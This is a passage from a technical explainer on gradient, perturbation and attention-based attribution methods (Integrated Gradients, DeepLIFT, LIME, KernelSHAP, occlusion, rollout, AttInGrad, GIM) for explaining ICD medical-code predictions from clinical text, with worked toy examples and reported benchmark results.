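The original rules do not cover products such as (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so the toy model here uses max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*) instead, which has the same value whenever *a* and *b* are 0 or 1. Between the all-zero reference and the full record, 1 − *a* − *b* falls from 1 to −1, and the max term falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.5, whereas the slope at the full record is 0. Each mention accounts for half of the drop in the max term, so each scores 6 × 0.5 = 3, and the drug again scores 1.

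Because of this shortcut, DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different DeepLIFT scores. In a transformer, attention also multiplies weights by vectors, and both depend on the text, so software that applies DeepLIFT needs additional treatment for these products.

When a code requires two findings, several methods can give one of them all the credit. For example, a network might score the code for hypertensive heart disease with heart failure by passing on only the weaker of two signals, min(*h*, *f*), where *h* = 1 for hypertensive heart disease and *f* = 3 for heart failure. InputXGrad, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule all give the entire score to *h*, although a coder would want to see both passages. Shrikumar and colleagues offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive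 and negative influences separately and gives each signal half the score. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same example and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

The problem also occurred in a network that Shrikumar and colleagues trained on simulated DNA. One label required two short patterns to be present. InputXGrad, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one pattern no credit. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this.

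### Logit or probability

An implementer can differentiate either the code's logit or its probability. By the chain rule, the two gradients differ by a single factor:

∂*p<sub>j</sub>*/∂**x**<sub>*i*</sub> = *p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*) ∂*z<sub>j</sub>*/∂**x**<sub>*i*</sub>

For saliency and InputXGrad, taking the gradient of the probability instead of the logit multiplies every token's score by the same factor, so the ranking of tokens for one code stays the same. It can still affect which tokens are highlighted if all codes share one threshold. The factor is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only 0.018 at a logit of 4, so a confident prediction could have no highlighted tokens because its probability has little room left to change.

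With Integrated Gradients, the factor varies along the path, so the proportions can change too. In the toy model, using the probability gives 0.41 for each of the two mentions and 0.11 for the drug, which sum to the rise in probability from 0.05 to 0.98. Each mention's score is now almost four times the drug's, instead of three times.

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to compute scores from the logit rather than the probability. A probability can rise by at most 1, so when a record contains a lot of evidence, each piece gets a smaller share. Equally strong mentions of hypertension in two records could then get very different scores.

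### The baseline input

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the model's output for the record and its output for a baseline, so the scores depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that a row of zeros is not a valid text. In the baseline for their translation network, they left the start-of-sentence and end-of-sentence markers unchanged.

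For medical coding, Edin and colleagues built a baseline from tokens that the encoder already knows. It has the same length *N* as the record and consists of a start token, *N* − 2 mask tokens and an end token. The start and end tokens are identical in the record and the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives them a score of zero and assigns all the attribution to the tokens between them.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero. This may not be the case for common codes. A model might give I10 a substantial probability on a row of mask tokens because many patients have hypertension, and the scores would then account only for the rise above that probability. An implementer can run the model on the baseline and check each code's probability.

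### From a vector to one score

Every method so far gives a token one number per embedding dimension, but highlighting a token requires a single score. Summing the numbers keeps the sign and preserves completeness. Edin and colleagues instead take the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) for both InputXGrad and Integrated Gradients.

Suppose the embeddings in the toy model have two numbers each, and Integrated Gradients produces these vectors:

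| Token | Vector | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mention | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Second mention | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Drug | (2, −1) | 1 | 2.24 |
| Total | | 7 | 8.24 |

The sums still add up to the change in the logit, but the norms do not. The norm also discards the sign. A token with the vector (−2, 1) would lower the logit by 1, yet its norm is 2.24, the same as the drug's. In "no history of hypertension", the word "no" could therefore get a high score for I10 because it lowers that code's logit. Software that uses the norm should check completeness before computing it.

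Adding also has a weakness, because large positive and negative entries can cancel. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested how much such choices matter by inserting artificial tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments and making the label depend on those tokens. BERT models trained on a mix of original and altered texts were almost always right on a test set where every text had such a token. Models trained only on the original texts scored 50%, no better than chance, so the first models must have used the artificial tokens.

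A faithful method should rank these tokens highest. When a single token determined the label, the share of texts in which it ranked first was:

| Method applied to BERT | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Saliency, mean of the entries | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| InputXGrad, summed | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, logit | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
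| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline, logit | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline, probability | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The simplest method did best, as long as it used the norm. Integrated Gradients worked better with mask tokens than with zeros, and better with logits than with probabilities, but going from 100 steps to 1,000 hardly helped. With a recurrent network, however, InputXGrad found the single token every time, so the results may not carry over to a coding model with label attention. Each text also had one of only two labels, and even the long reviews averaged only about 200 tokens.

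These results favour the norm for finding the tokens that matter, but the problem with "no" remains. A coding tool could rank tokens by the norm and use the signed sum to mark those that count against the code.

### Gradients in a chunked model

In a model such as PLM-ICD, which encodes a record in separate chunks and combines them with label attention, the gradient has a structure that can be worked out exactly. The logit is a weighted sum over the encoded positions:

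*z<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>ji</sub>* *r<sub>ji</sub>*,  where *r<sub>ji</sub>* = **u**<sub>*j*</sub> · **h**<sub>*i*</sub>

As before, *a<sub>ji</sub>* is the attention weight, **h**<sub>*i*</sub> is the encoder's output and **u**<sub>*j*</sub> is the code's learned vector. Changing **h**<sub>*i*</sub> affects the logit by changing both *r<sub>ji</sub>*, the value that position *i* adds to the sum, and *e<sub>ji</sub>*, the relevance score from which softmax computes the weights.

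The change in *r<sub>ji</sub>* contributes *a<sub>ji</sub>* **u**<sub>*j*</sub> to the gradient. For the relevance score, the derivative of softmax gives:

∂*z<sub>j</sub>*/∂*e<sub>ji</sub>* = *a<sub>ji</sub>*(*r<sub>ji</sub>* − *z<sub>j</sub>*)

Raising a position's relevance therefore increases the code's logit only if that position's value is above the current weighted average, which is the logit itself. In the earlier three-token example of label attention, "lisinopril" has a weight of 0.27 and a value of 1, while the logit is 2.4. The token adds 0.27 to the logit, but raising its relevance would lower the logit by taking weight away from "hypertension".

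Writing **q**<sub>*ji*</sub> for the gradient of *e<sub>ji</sub>* with respect to **h**<sub>*i*</sub>, the two parts combine into:

∂*z<sub>j</sub>*/∂**h**<sub>*i*</sub> = *a<sub>ji</sub>* [ **u**<sub>*j*</sub> + (*r<sub>ji</sub>* − *z<sub>j</sub>*) **q**<sub>*ji*</sub> ]

The attention weight multiplies everything. To get back to the input embeddings, backpropagation passes through the encoder, where the embedding of token *i* can affect only the outputs in its own chunk, *C*(*i*):

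∂*z<sub>j</sub>*/∂**x**<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*m* ∈ *C*(*i*)</sub> (∂**h**<sub>*m*</sub>/∂**x**<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> ∂*z<sub>j</sub>*/∂**h**<sub>*m*</sub>

Every term in this sum contains an attention weight from the same chunk. If a chunk gets 0.001 of the total label attention for I10, the gradients for all its tokens are scaled down to about that level, unless the encoder is unusually sensitive there. PLM-CA, the variant with standard cross-attention, has the same factor because its last layers also begin with a weighted sum over positions.

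The sum also shows how gradients can give a high score to a word that receives little label attention. When label attention falls on a comma that carries information about hypertension, the gradient passes back from that position through the encoder to every token that influenced it, so the word "hypertension" can still score high.

Integrated Gradients can also give credit to a chunk that gets almost no attention on the real record. When the baseline is all mask tokens, the chunks between the first and the last are identical, so the encoder produces the same vectors for each. In a record of 24 chunks, each begins with about 1/24 of the label attention. The attention may shift from a second mention of hypertension to the first only later on the path, after the second mention has accumulated some gradient.

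### Repeated evidence and softmax attention

Now suppose a record mentions hypertension in two different chunks. Each mention has a relevance score of 4 and a value of 3, and "pneumonia" has a relevance score of 0 and a value of −2. Each mention of hypertension gets a weight of 0.495, and the logit is 2.95. Removing one mention from the sum lowers the logit only to 2.91, because softmax shifts nearly all of its weight to the other. Removing both lowers it to −2.

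Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this effect attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They prove that it makes the gradient with respect to an attention score almost zero when the heavily weighted positions contribute similar information. Here the derivative for each mention's relevance score is 0.495 × (3 − 2.95), or about 0.02.

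With label attention, the part of the gradient that passes through the value, 0.495 **u**<sub>*j*</sub>, remains, so the gradients for the two mentions do not drop to zero as they did in the toy model. Repetition still shrinks them, however. If a record mentioned hypertension five times with equal relevance, each mention would have only a fifth of the weight and a correspondingly small gradient. The encoder's own attention layers can add to the problem, since mentions in the same chunk can affect each other.

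The method that Edin, Christensen and colleagues propose, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes backpropagation in three places:

- At each softmax, it computes the gradient as if the attention scores were half as large. This spreads the weights more evenly. In the example, "pneumonia" goes from a weight of 0.01 to 0.06, and the gradient for each mention's relevance score becomes several times larger.
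- At each layer normalisation (layernorm), it treats the scaling factor as fixed. Otherwise the gradient includes the way the rescaling compensates for a missing part.
- Where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, it halves the gradient. For a product *hf* with both inputs equal to 1, InputXGrad gives each a score of 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1.

Layer normalisation matters especially for PLM-CA because the model normalises the weighted sum just before computing the logit, so doubling that sum would leave the logit unchanged. If InputXGrad is applied to the terms of the sum, their signed scores therefore add up to zero, however strong the evidence is. Holding the normalisation's scaling factor fixed removes this constraint.

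The researchers tested GIM on seven language models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is higher when removing the top-scoring tokens changes the output more. For the smallest model, LLaMA-3.2 1B, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the results were:

| Method | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.33 |
| InputXGrad | 0.39 |
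| AttnLRP (a 2024 method with its own rules for attention) | 0.60 |
| GIM | 0.62 |
| GIM without the softmax change | 0.60 |
| GIM without the halving | 0.49 |
| GIM without the fixed scaling factor | 0.34 |

Most of the gain here came from the changes to normalisation and products. In the other tests too, removing the softmax change usually made little difference, and for some models it improved the score. AttnLRP also beat GIM in several of those tests.

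The six datasets covered yes/no questions, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech, and none contained clinical text. The models were general language models without label attention. PyHealth now includes GIM, so researchers can apply it to health models, but its benefit for medical coding is still unknown. In 2024, Edin and colleagues tested InputXGrad, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on MDACE, a clinical dataset.

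### What the scores cost

Backpropagation starts from one output, so each code needs its own backward pass. The discharge summaries in the MDACE test set have about 14 codes each, so Saliency and InputXGrad need one forward pass and about 14 backward passes per summary. DeepLIFT needs the same number of backward passes and one more forward pass, for the reference.

Integrated Gradients needs one backward pass per step for each code, so the 14 codes take 700 passes with 50 steps and 4,200 with 300. Explaining all 8,922 codes of MIMIC-III with 50 steps would take about 446,000 passes, so in practice software would compute scores only for the codes that the model proposes or that a coder asks about.

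When a record is split into chunks, the software could reduce computation by skipping the encoder's backward pass for any chunk with almost no label attention, since that chunk gets almost no gradient. With Integrated Gradients, it would have to recheck the chunks at every step, because the attention weights change along the path.

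## Scores computed by removing or masking text

Perturbation methods need no gradients, so they also work on a vendor's model that returns only probabilities. Occlusion masks one token at a time. LIME and KernelSHAP mask many tokens at once and fit a linear model to the results, which lets them detect evidence that appears more than once in the record. On a record of several thousand tokens, all three need far more computation than InputXGrad.

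### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces token *i* with a mask token and measures how far the code's probability falls:

*O<sub>ji</sub>* = *p<sub>j</sub>*(**x**) − *p<sub>j</sub>*(**x**<sub>∖*i*</sub>)

Here **x**<sub>∖*i*</sub> is the record with token *i* masked. For a record of *N* tokens, the software runs the model *N* + 1 times, once on the full record and once with each token masked. Every run produces a probability for every code, so the same runs give scores for all codes, whereas backpropagation requires a separate pass for each code.

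Masking a token keeps the record's length the same. Deleting it would shift all the later tokens by one position and, in a model that reads the record in chunks, move some of them into a different chunk. The change in output would then include the effects of this shift as well as the loss of the token.

The toy model from the previous section has two mentions of hypertension, either of which is enough for I10, and a drug that adds a little. Masking its three tokens in every combination gives:

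| Masked tokens | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.982 |
| One mention | 4 | 0.982 |
| Drug | 3 | 0.953 |
| One mention and the drug | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both mentions | −2 | 0.119 |
| All three | −3 | 0.047 |

Occlusion uses only the first three rows. It gives each mention a score of 0 and the drug a score of 0.029, so the drug ranks first, even though masking both mentions together would nearly eliminate the prediction. With label attention, repeated mentions usually get very small scores rather than exactly 0.

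Masking tokens in pairs would solve the problem for two mentions. But a 3,072-token record has about 4.7 million pairs, and a third mention would hide the effect again.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates the model near one record with a simple linear model. For text, it works as follows:

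1. The software creates many masked versions of the record. For each, it draws at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
2. It runs the model on every version and notes the code's probability.
3. It gives each version a weight that is larger the more the version resembles the full record.
4. It fits a linear model to the results and uses the coefficients as attribution scores.

The linear model is *g*(**z**) = *w*<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>*, where *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if a version keeps word *i* and 0 if not. The fit minimises the weighted squared error over all versions:

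Σ<sub>**z**</sub> π(**z**) (*f*(**z**) − *g*(**z**))²,  π(**z**) = exp(−*D*(**z**)²/σ²)

Here *f*(**z**) is the model's output for the masked version, *D* is the version's distance from the full record, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME limits the explanation to *K* words. It selects them with Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, and then refits the linear model on those words alone.

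In the toy model, the result depends on the weights. Suppose the software uses all eight masked versions, fits the logit instead of the probability, and multiplies a version's weight by a fixed factor for each masked token:

| Factor per masked token | Each mention | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all versions count equally) | 3 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1/9 | 0.6 | 1 |

With equal weights, the two mentions rank first. When the weight falls steeply, versions with both mentions masked have little influence, and the drug ranks first, as it does with occlusion. The choice of σ therefore affects how much credit repeated evidence gets.

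Ribeiro and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating the text as a bag of words, with each distinct word as one unit. Masking a unit then sets that word's count to zero, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) explain in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. If both mentions in the toy model are the word "hypertension", they disappear together, and the linear fit gives the word a score of 6 and the drug a score of 1. If one is abbreviated to "HTN", they remain separate units. Coders meet both forms. Beckh and colleagues counted 133 evidence spans for I10 in MDACE, with eight different wordings. A single score per word also cannot show which mention mattered, so "hypertension" gets the same score in "mother has hypertension" as in the patient's own diagnosis.

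An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows why masking can be useful even when the highlighted words look wrong. They trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly labeled 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A coding model could learn a similar shortcut from a phrase in one department's template.

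### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a total among players according to what each adds. Here the players are tokens and the total is the change in output between a fully masked record and the full one. For a record with *M* tokens, the value of token *i* is:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] · [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

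The sum covers every set *S* of tokens other than *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when the record keeps only the tokens in *S*. The result is the same as starting from a fully masked record, revealing the tokens in random order, and averaging how much the output changes when token *i* appears.

In the toy model, the first mention appears before the second in half of the possible orders, and in those it raises the logit by 6. In the other half it adds nothing, so its average is 3. The second mention also gets 3, and the drug gets 1 because it always adds 1. These values match those from Integrated Gradients. If the software uses probabilities instead of logits, each mention gets about 0.45 and the drug 0.04.

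Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the change in output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME does not guarantee the first property. In the toy model with equal weights, LIME's linear model has an intercept of −1.5 and predicts a logit of 5.5 for the full record, but the true logit is 4.

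An exact calculation needs every combination of masked tokens, or 2<sup>*M*</sup> runs. That is 8 runs for three tokens but more than a billion for 30. KernelSHAP, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee propose, follows LIME's procedure with a different weight for a version that keeps *k* of the *M* tokens:

π(*k*) = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) · *k* · (*M* − *k*)]

C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tokens from *M*. The weight is infinite for the full record and the fully masked one, which forces the linear model to match the true output for both. The regression gives exact Shapley values if it uses all combinations. In practice, the software estimates these values from a sample of combinations.

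Even the exact values simplify the model. With scores of 3, 3 and 1, the linear approximation for the toy model is *g* = −3 + 3*a* + 3*b* + *d*. When only one mention remains, this approximation predicts a logit 3 too low, because a sum of separate scores cannot represent the fact that either mention is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the masked versions and showing the result to the user. A coding tool could treat a poor fit as a warning that the scores miss an interaction.

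### The cost on a long record

For a MIMIC-III discharge summary of median length, occlusion needs 2,406 runs. A chunked model such as PLM-ICD could do this with less computation, because masking one token changes the encoder's output only for that token's chunk. Software could store the other chunks' outputs, re-encode only the masked token's 128-token chunk and repeat the label attention. Occluding every token in a full input of 3,072 tokens would then take about as much encoder computation as 128 ordinary runs. LIME and KernelSHAP benefit much less, since most of their masked versions change nearly every chunk.

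LIME's running time depends on the number of masked versions and the speed of the model. With 5,000 versions, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

Edin and colleagues report that LIME and KernelSHAP, as implemented in the software library Captum, took around 45 minutes per record on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The records were up to 6,000 tokens long. That is too slow for a coder who wants an explanation while reviewing a record, and at that rate one GPU could explain about 32 records a day.

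The 61 discharge summaries in the MDACE test set would take about 46 hours to process for each trained model. Edin and colleagues had 50 trained models, which would have taken one GPU about three months, so they ran the perturbation methods on only one. Their results for gradients and attention, in contrast, are averages over ten training runs with different seeds (random starting points). On the one model tested with perturbation methods, KernelSHAP's highlights matched the coders' evidence less well than those from LIME or occlusion.

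Using fewer masked versions saves time but makes the scores noisier. Suppose the logit for I10 has a standard deviation of 2 across the versions, and the software estimates a token's effect by subtracting the average logit without it from the average logit with it. With 100 versions, half of which keep the token, the standard error is 0.4. In a record with 3,000 irrelevant tokens, about 150 would appear to change the logit by at least 0.8 by chance, which is close to the drug's real effect of 1 in the toy model. With 5,000 versions, the standard error falls to 0.06.

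### Heavily masked records

LIME and KernelSHAP can detect repeated evidence only from masked versions of the record in which every mention is missing. LIME chooses at random how many words to keep, so if two mentions are masked separately, both are missing in about a third of its versions. These versions keep only a quarter of the record on average. With five mentions, all are missing in about a sixth of the versions, which keep a seventh of the record on average.

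KernelSHAP relies even more on versions that keep almost all or almost none of the record. If software samples versions of a 3,072-token record in proportion to their KernelSHAP weights, about 17% of the samples keep ten tokens or fewer. A coding model trained on complete discharge summaries had no such text in its training data, so its output on these samples may be a poor guide to how it processes a real record.

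Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, examined how masking affects a model that predicts whether a patient will have a long hospital stay. They wrote a short note about a patient with chest pain and used LIME to create 500 masked versions. The model gave 86 of them, including some that were nearly meaningless, a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. These predictions are not necessarily wrong, since a few remaining words such as "nitroglycerin" may be enough for the model. But they show that a confident prediction does not mean the masked text resembles a real note.

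Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values avoids unnatural text in principle, because it averages the model's output over realistic inputs that share the kept words. Masking a record only approximates this average, with less computation. But averaging over realistic inputs can give credit to words that don't affect the model's output. Records that mention lisinopril usually mention hypertension too, so the average output for I10 would be high whenever the drug's name remained, even if the name itself had no effect.

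### LIME and SHAP on clinical notes

*Evaluation of LIME and SHAP in Explaining Automatic ICD-10 Classifications* (Dolk, Davidsen and colleagues, 2022) applied LIME and SHAP to a BERT model trained on Swedish clinical text. The model assigned 18 codes to discharge summaries from gastrointestinal care and reached a micro-F1 of 97 out of 100. The original data had 263 codes, but the researchers kept only those with at least 100 summaries each.

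Seven physicians and one professional coder rated SHAP and LIME explanations for 15 randomly chosen summaries from 1 to 5 for trust, satisfaction and usefulness. Each explanation showed the ten most influential words for the most probable code, using the same colours for both methods. SHAP averaged about 3.0 on each question and LIME about 2.4, and all three differences were statistically significant.

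The comparison may understate what LIME can do. Dolk and colleagues had limited computing power and gave it only 100 masked versions of each summary, so some of the words it highlighted may have been noise. They also describe an earlier Swedish study by Rebane and colleagues on predicting adverse drug events, in which medical experts found that SHAP showed more efficiently than attention how features combined to produce a prediction. *Implementation of specialised attention mechanisms* covers attention-based ICD-10 coding of gastrointestinal summaries in English, Spanish and Swedish.

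Miok and colleagues trained their length-of-stay model on 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. They collected LIME's ten highest-scoring tokens for each of 20 summaries. The most frequent included underscores, numbers and the words "no", "and" and "Your". After the researchers filtered out such tokens, medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" led the list. This count favors common words because they occur in almost every summary. It also doesn't show whether these words scored highly because of LIME's sampling noise or because the model uses them, as it might use "no", which can reverse the meaning of a finding.

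### Masking larger units

Masking larger pieces of text reduces the number of runs. The figures below are for occlusion on a record of 2,000 words, assuming 1.35 tokens per word, 15 words per sentence and ten sections:

| Unit | Runs | Detail lost |
|---|---|---|
| Token | about 2,700 | None |
| Word | about 2,000 | Which part of a word mattered |
| Sentence | about 130 | Which words in the sentence mattered |
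| Section | 11 | Which sentences mattered |

Whole words are usually the better unit for a reader. Beckh and colleagues found that coders' evidence spans average only about two tokens, so sentences are much coarser than the evidence. With sentence-level highlighting, the codes for both conditions in "Discharge diagnoses: pneumonia, hypertension" would get the same highlight. If a record is divided into ten sections, exact Shapley values need only 1,024 model runs, but a coder would still have to search each highlighted section.

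Removing whole medical entities is a compromise between removing words and removing sentences. Miok and colleagues recommend scoring entities because token scores split terms such as "chronic kidney disease". Douglas and colleagues' annotations contain about 213 entities per discharge summary, so occlusion would take roughly 214 model runs per summary. Words outside the entities, such as "no", and diagnoses that the entity extractor missed would get no score.

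Hierarchical search masks large units first and divides only the highest-scoring ones. The software might mask each of ten sections, then each sentence in the two highest-scoring sections, and finally each word in the three highest-scoring sentences. Under the same assumptions, this takes about 80 runs and still produces scores for individual words.

Repeated mentions can cause errors in the first step of the search. The invented discharge summary mentions hypertension in its opening sentence and again in its discharge diagnoses. If either mention is enough for the model, masking either passage alone has no effect, so the search discards both and continues to the sentence about lisinopril. Computing Shapley values for the sections first would give both passages credit. The software would then have to keep one passage masked while it searched the other, because the other mention would otherwise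 hide the effect again.

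## Attention weights and their product with gradients

A model with label attention scores tokens without gradients or masking. To predict I10, it gives every token in the record a weight, and most earlier coding papers presented the tokens with the highest weights as the explanation. These weights can be misleading because the encoder may have moved a word's information to a nearby comma or line break before the label attention step. AttInGrad multiplies each weight by the token's InputXGrad score, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

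### Reading label attention as an explanation

To make its prediction, the model has to compute the weights *a<sub>ji</sub>* for every code in a single run, so the software only needs to keep them. In their work on MDACE, Cheng and colleagues highlight every token whose weight exceeds a fixed threshold and call this the simplest baseline.

An attention weight does not show whether a position raises or lowers the logit, as with "pneumonia" in the earlier three-token example. Different weights can also give the same prediction. Suppose a record mentions hypertension twice, both mentions have a value of 3, and "pneumonia" has a value of −2. Weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 give a logit of 2.95, and so do weights of 0.99, 0 and 0.01. The second set would highlight only one mention of hypertension, but the output gives no reason to prefer either set.

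*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) tested this idea on recurrent networks that read clinical notes by replacing the attention weights with alternatives and recording how much the output changed. It argues that alternative weights that yield an equivalent prediction are an equally good explanation. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes the wider dispute, which also concerned a successor of CAML. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention can give misleading explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the explanations are often plausible even when they are not faithful.

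The attention weights matter in PLM-CA because they alone distinguish one code from another. However, the model assigns them to encoded positions, not to the words a medical coder sees.

### Information stored at other positions

Because the encoder mixes information between positions, the vector at a comma may mostly represent a nearby diagnosis. In "woman with hypertension, here for fever", a model could correctly predict I10 while giving nearly all its label attention to the comma, so the highlight would fall on the comma rather than on "hypertension".

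Edin and colleagues point out that nothing in training discourages this. The loss depends only on the predicted codes, so the encoder can store the information at any position that label attention can access. That position may differ between models trained from different seeds.

Research on other models makes this plausible. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) compared BERT's vectors for the same token in two versions of a sentence. The vectors for punctuation varied more than those for other tokens, and those for commas and full stops varied most, even where the punctuation played the same role in both versions.

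Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. The text was easiest to reconstruct from punctuation and words such as "the", and nouns were among the hardest tokens to reconstruct it from. The language models they studied generate text from left to right, unlike the encoders used for medical coding. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that the role of punctuation also varies between models. In GPT-2, full stops and question marks in the later layers held everything needed to answer a question. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in only three layers and never both sufficient and necessary.

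### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's attention over its heads (the parallel sets of attention weights in a layer) to get a matrix **W**<sup>(ℓ)</sup>. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so they mix in the identity matrix **I**, which represents a position keeping its own information:

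**M**<sup>(ℓ)</sup> = 0.5 **W**<sup>(ℓ)</sup> + 0.5 **I**

They then multiply the matrices of all *L* layers. For a coding model, Edin and colleagues add a last multiplication by the label attention weights:

**R** = **M**<sup>(*L*)</sup> ⋯ **M**<sup>(1)</sup>

*s<sub>ji</sub>* = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *a<sub>jm</sub>* *R<sub>mi</sub>*

Suppose label attention for I10 puts 0.7 on a comma and 0.1 on "hypertension". In each of two encoder layers, the comma attends 0.8 to "hypertension" and 0.2 to itself, while "hypertension" attends only to itself. Averaging each layer's attention with the identity changes the comma's weights to 0.4 on the word and 0.6 on itself. Over two layers, these become 0.64 on the word and 0.36 on itself. The rollout score is therefore 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.64, or about 0.55, for the word and about 0.25 for the comma, so the highlight moves from the comma to the word.

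Abnar and Zuidema first tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. The rank correlation between the last layer's attention and the scores from masking one token at a time was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The correlation with gradients rose only from 0.46 to 0.54. On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, it rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

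Rollout failed on medical coding. Edin and colleagues used F1 to compare the tokens each method highlighted with those that coders had marked as evidence. Rollout scored 3.1 out of 100, compared with about 37 for the label attention weights alone. Fewer than 2% of the tokens it highlighted were evidence.

One possible reason is that repeated averaging removes the differences between positions. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows of **R**:

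κ(**R**) = ½ max<sub>*m*,*n*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*R<sub>mi</sub>* − *R<sub>ni</sub>*|

When κ is close to zero, all rows are nearly the same list of numbers **v**. In transformers that predicted age from blood chemistry and similar measurements, κ fell as more layers were included.

If the same happened in a chunked coding model, each chunk would have its own common row, because the encoder does not mix information between chunks. A token's score would then be close to its entry in that row multiplied by the chunk's total label attention. Within a chunk, every code would rank the tokens in the same order, so I10 and the pneumonia code would highlight the same words. Biccari and colleagues studied tables of measurements rather than text, and nobody has shown that this effect explains the result on MDACE.

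### Attention times its own gradient

Another method multiplies each label attention weight by the gradient of the code's output *f<sub>j</sub>* with respect to that weight:

*s<sub>ji</sub>* = *a<sub>ji</sub>* · |∂*f<sub>j</sub>*/∂*a<sub>ji</sub>*|

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient is meant to correct for weights on vectors that hardly affect the code. In PLM-ICD, the gradient of the logit with respect to a weight is the position's value, *r<sub>ji</sub>*. In the three-token example, "hypertension" has a weight of 0.72 and a value of 3, so the product is 2.16. The product is 0.27 for "lisinopril" and less than 0.03 for "pneumonia".

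Edin and colleagues take the absolute value of the product, which hides whether a position counts for or against the code. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) keeps the sign. It also describes a gradient-free variant that multiplies each attention weight by the norm of the position's value vector.

None of these versions corrects for information that has moved to another token. If a comma's vector describes hypertension, its weight and its value are both high, so the product is still high for the comma. This fits the result on MDACE, where attention times its gradient had an F1 of 34.8, slightly below attention alone.

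### AttInGrad

Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and InputXGrad often made different mistakes, so they multiplied the two scores:

*s<sub>ji</sub>* = *a<sub>ji</sub>* · ‖ **x**<sub>*i*</sub> ⊙ ∂*f<sub>j</sub>*/∂**x**<sub>*i*</sub> ‖<sub>2</sub>

The gradient here is with respect to the token's input embedding, so it passes back through the whole encoder. A token needs a reasonably high score from both methods to rank near the top. The following invented scores for I10 show the effect:

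| Token | Attention | InputXGrad | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| "hypertension" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| Drug name | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The bracket has the highest attention weight. Multiplying attention by the gradient gives "hypertension" a score nine times that of the bracket and the drug, which tie for second. Adding the two scores would work less well, because the bracket would have 0.45 and still rank above the drug, which would have 0.30.

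The product takes no more computation than InputXGrad, since the attention weights are already available. Its scores are never negative and do not add up to the change in the logit, so they can only be used to rank tokens or to select those that pass a threshold.

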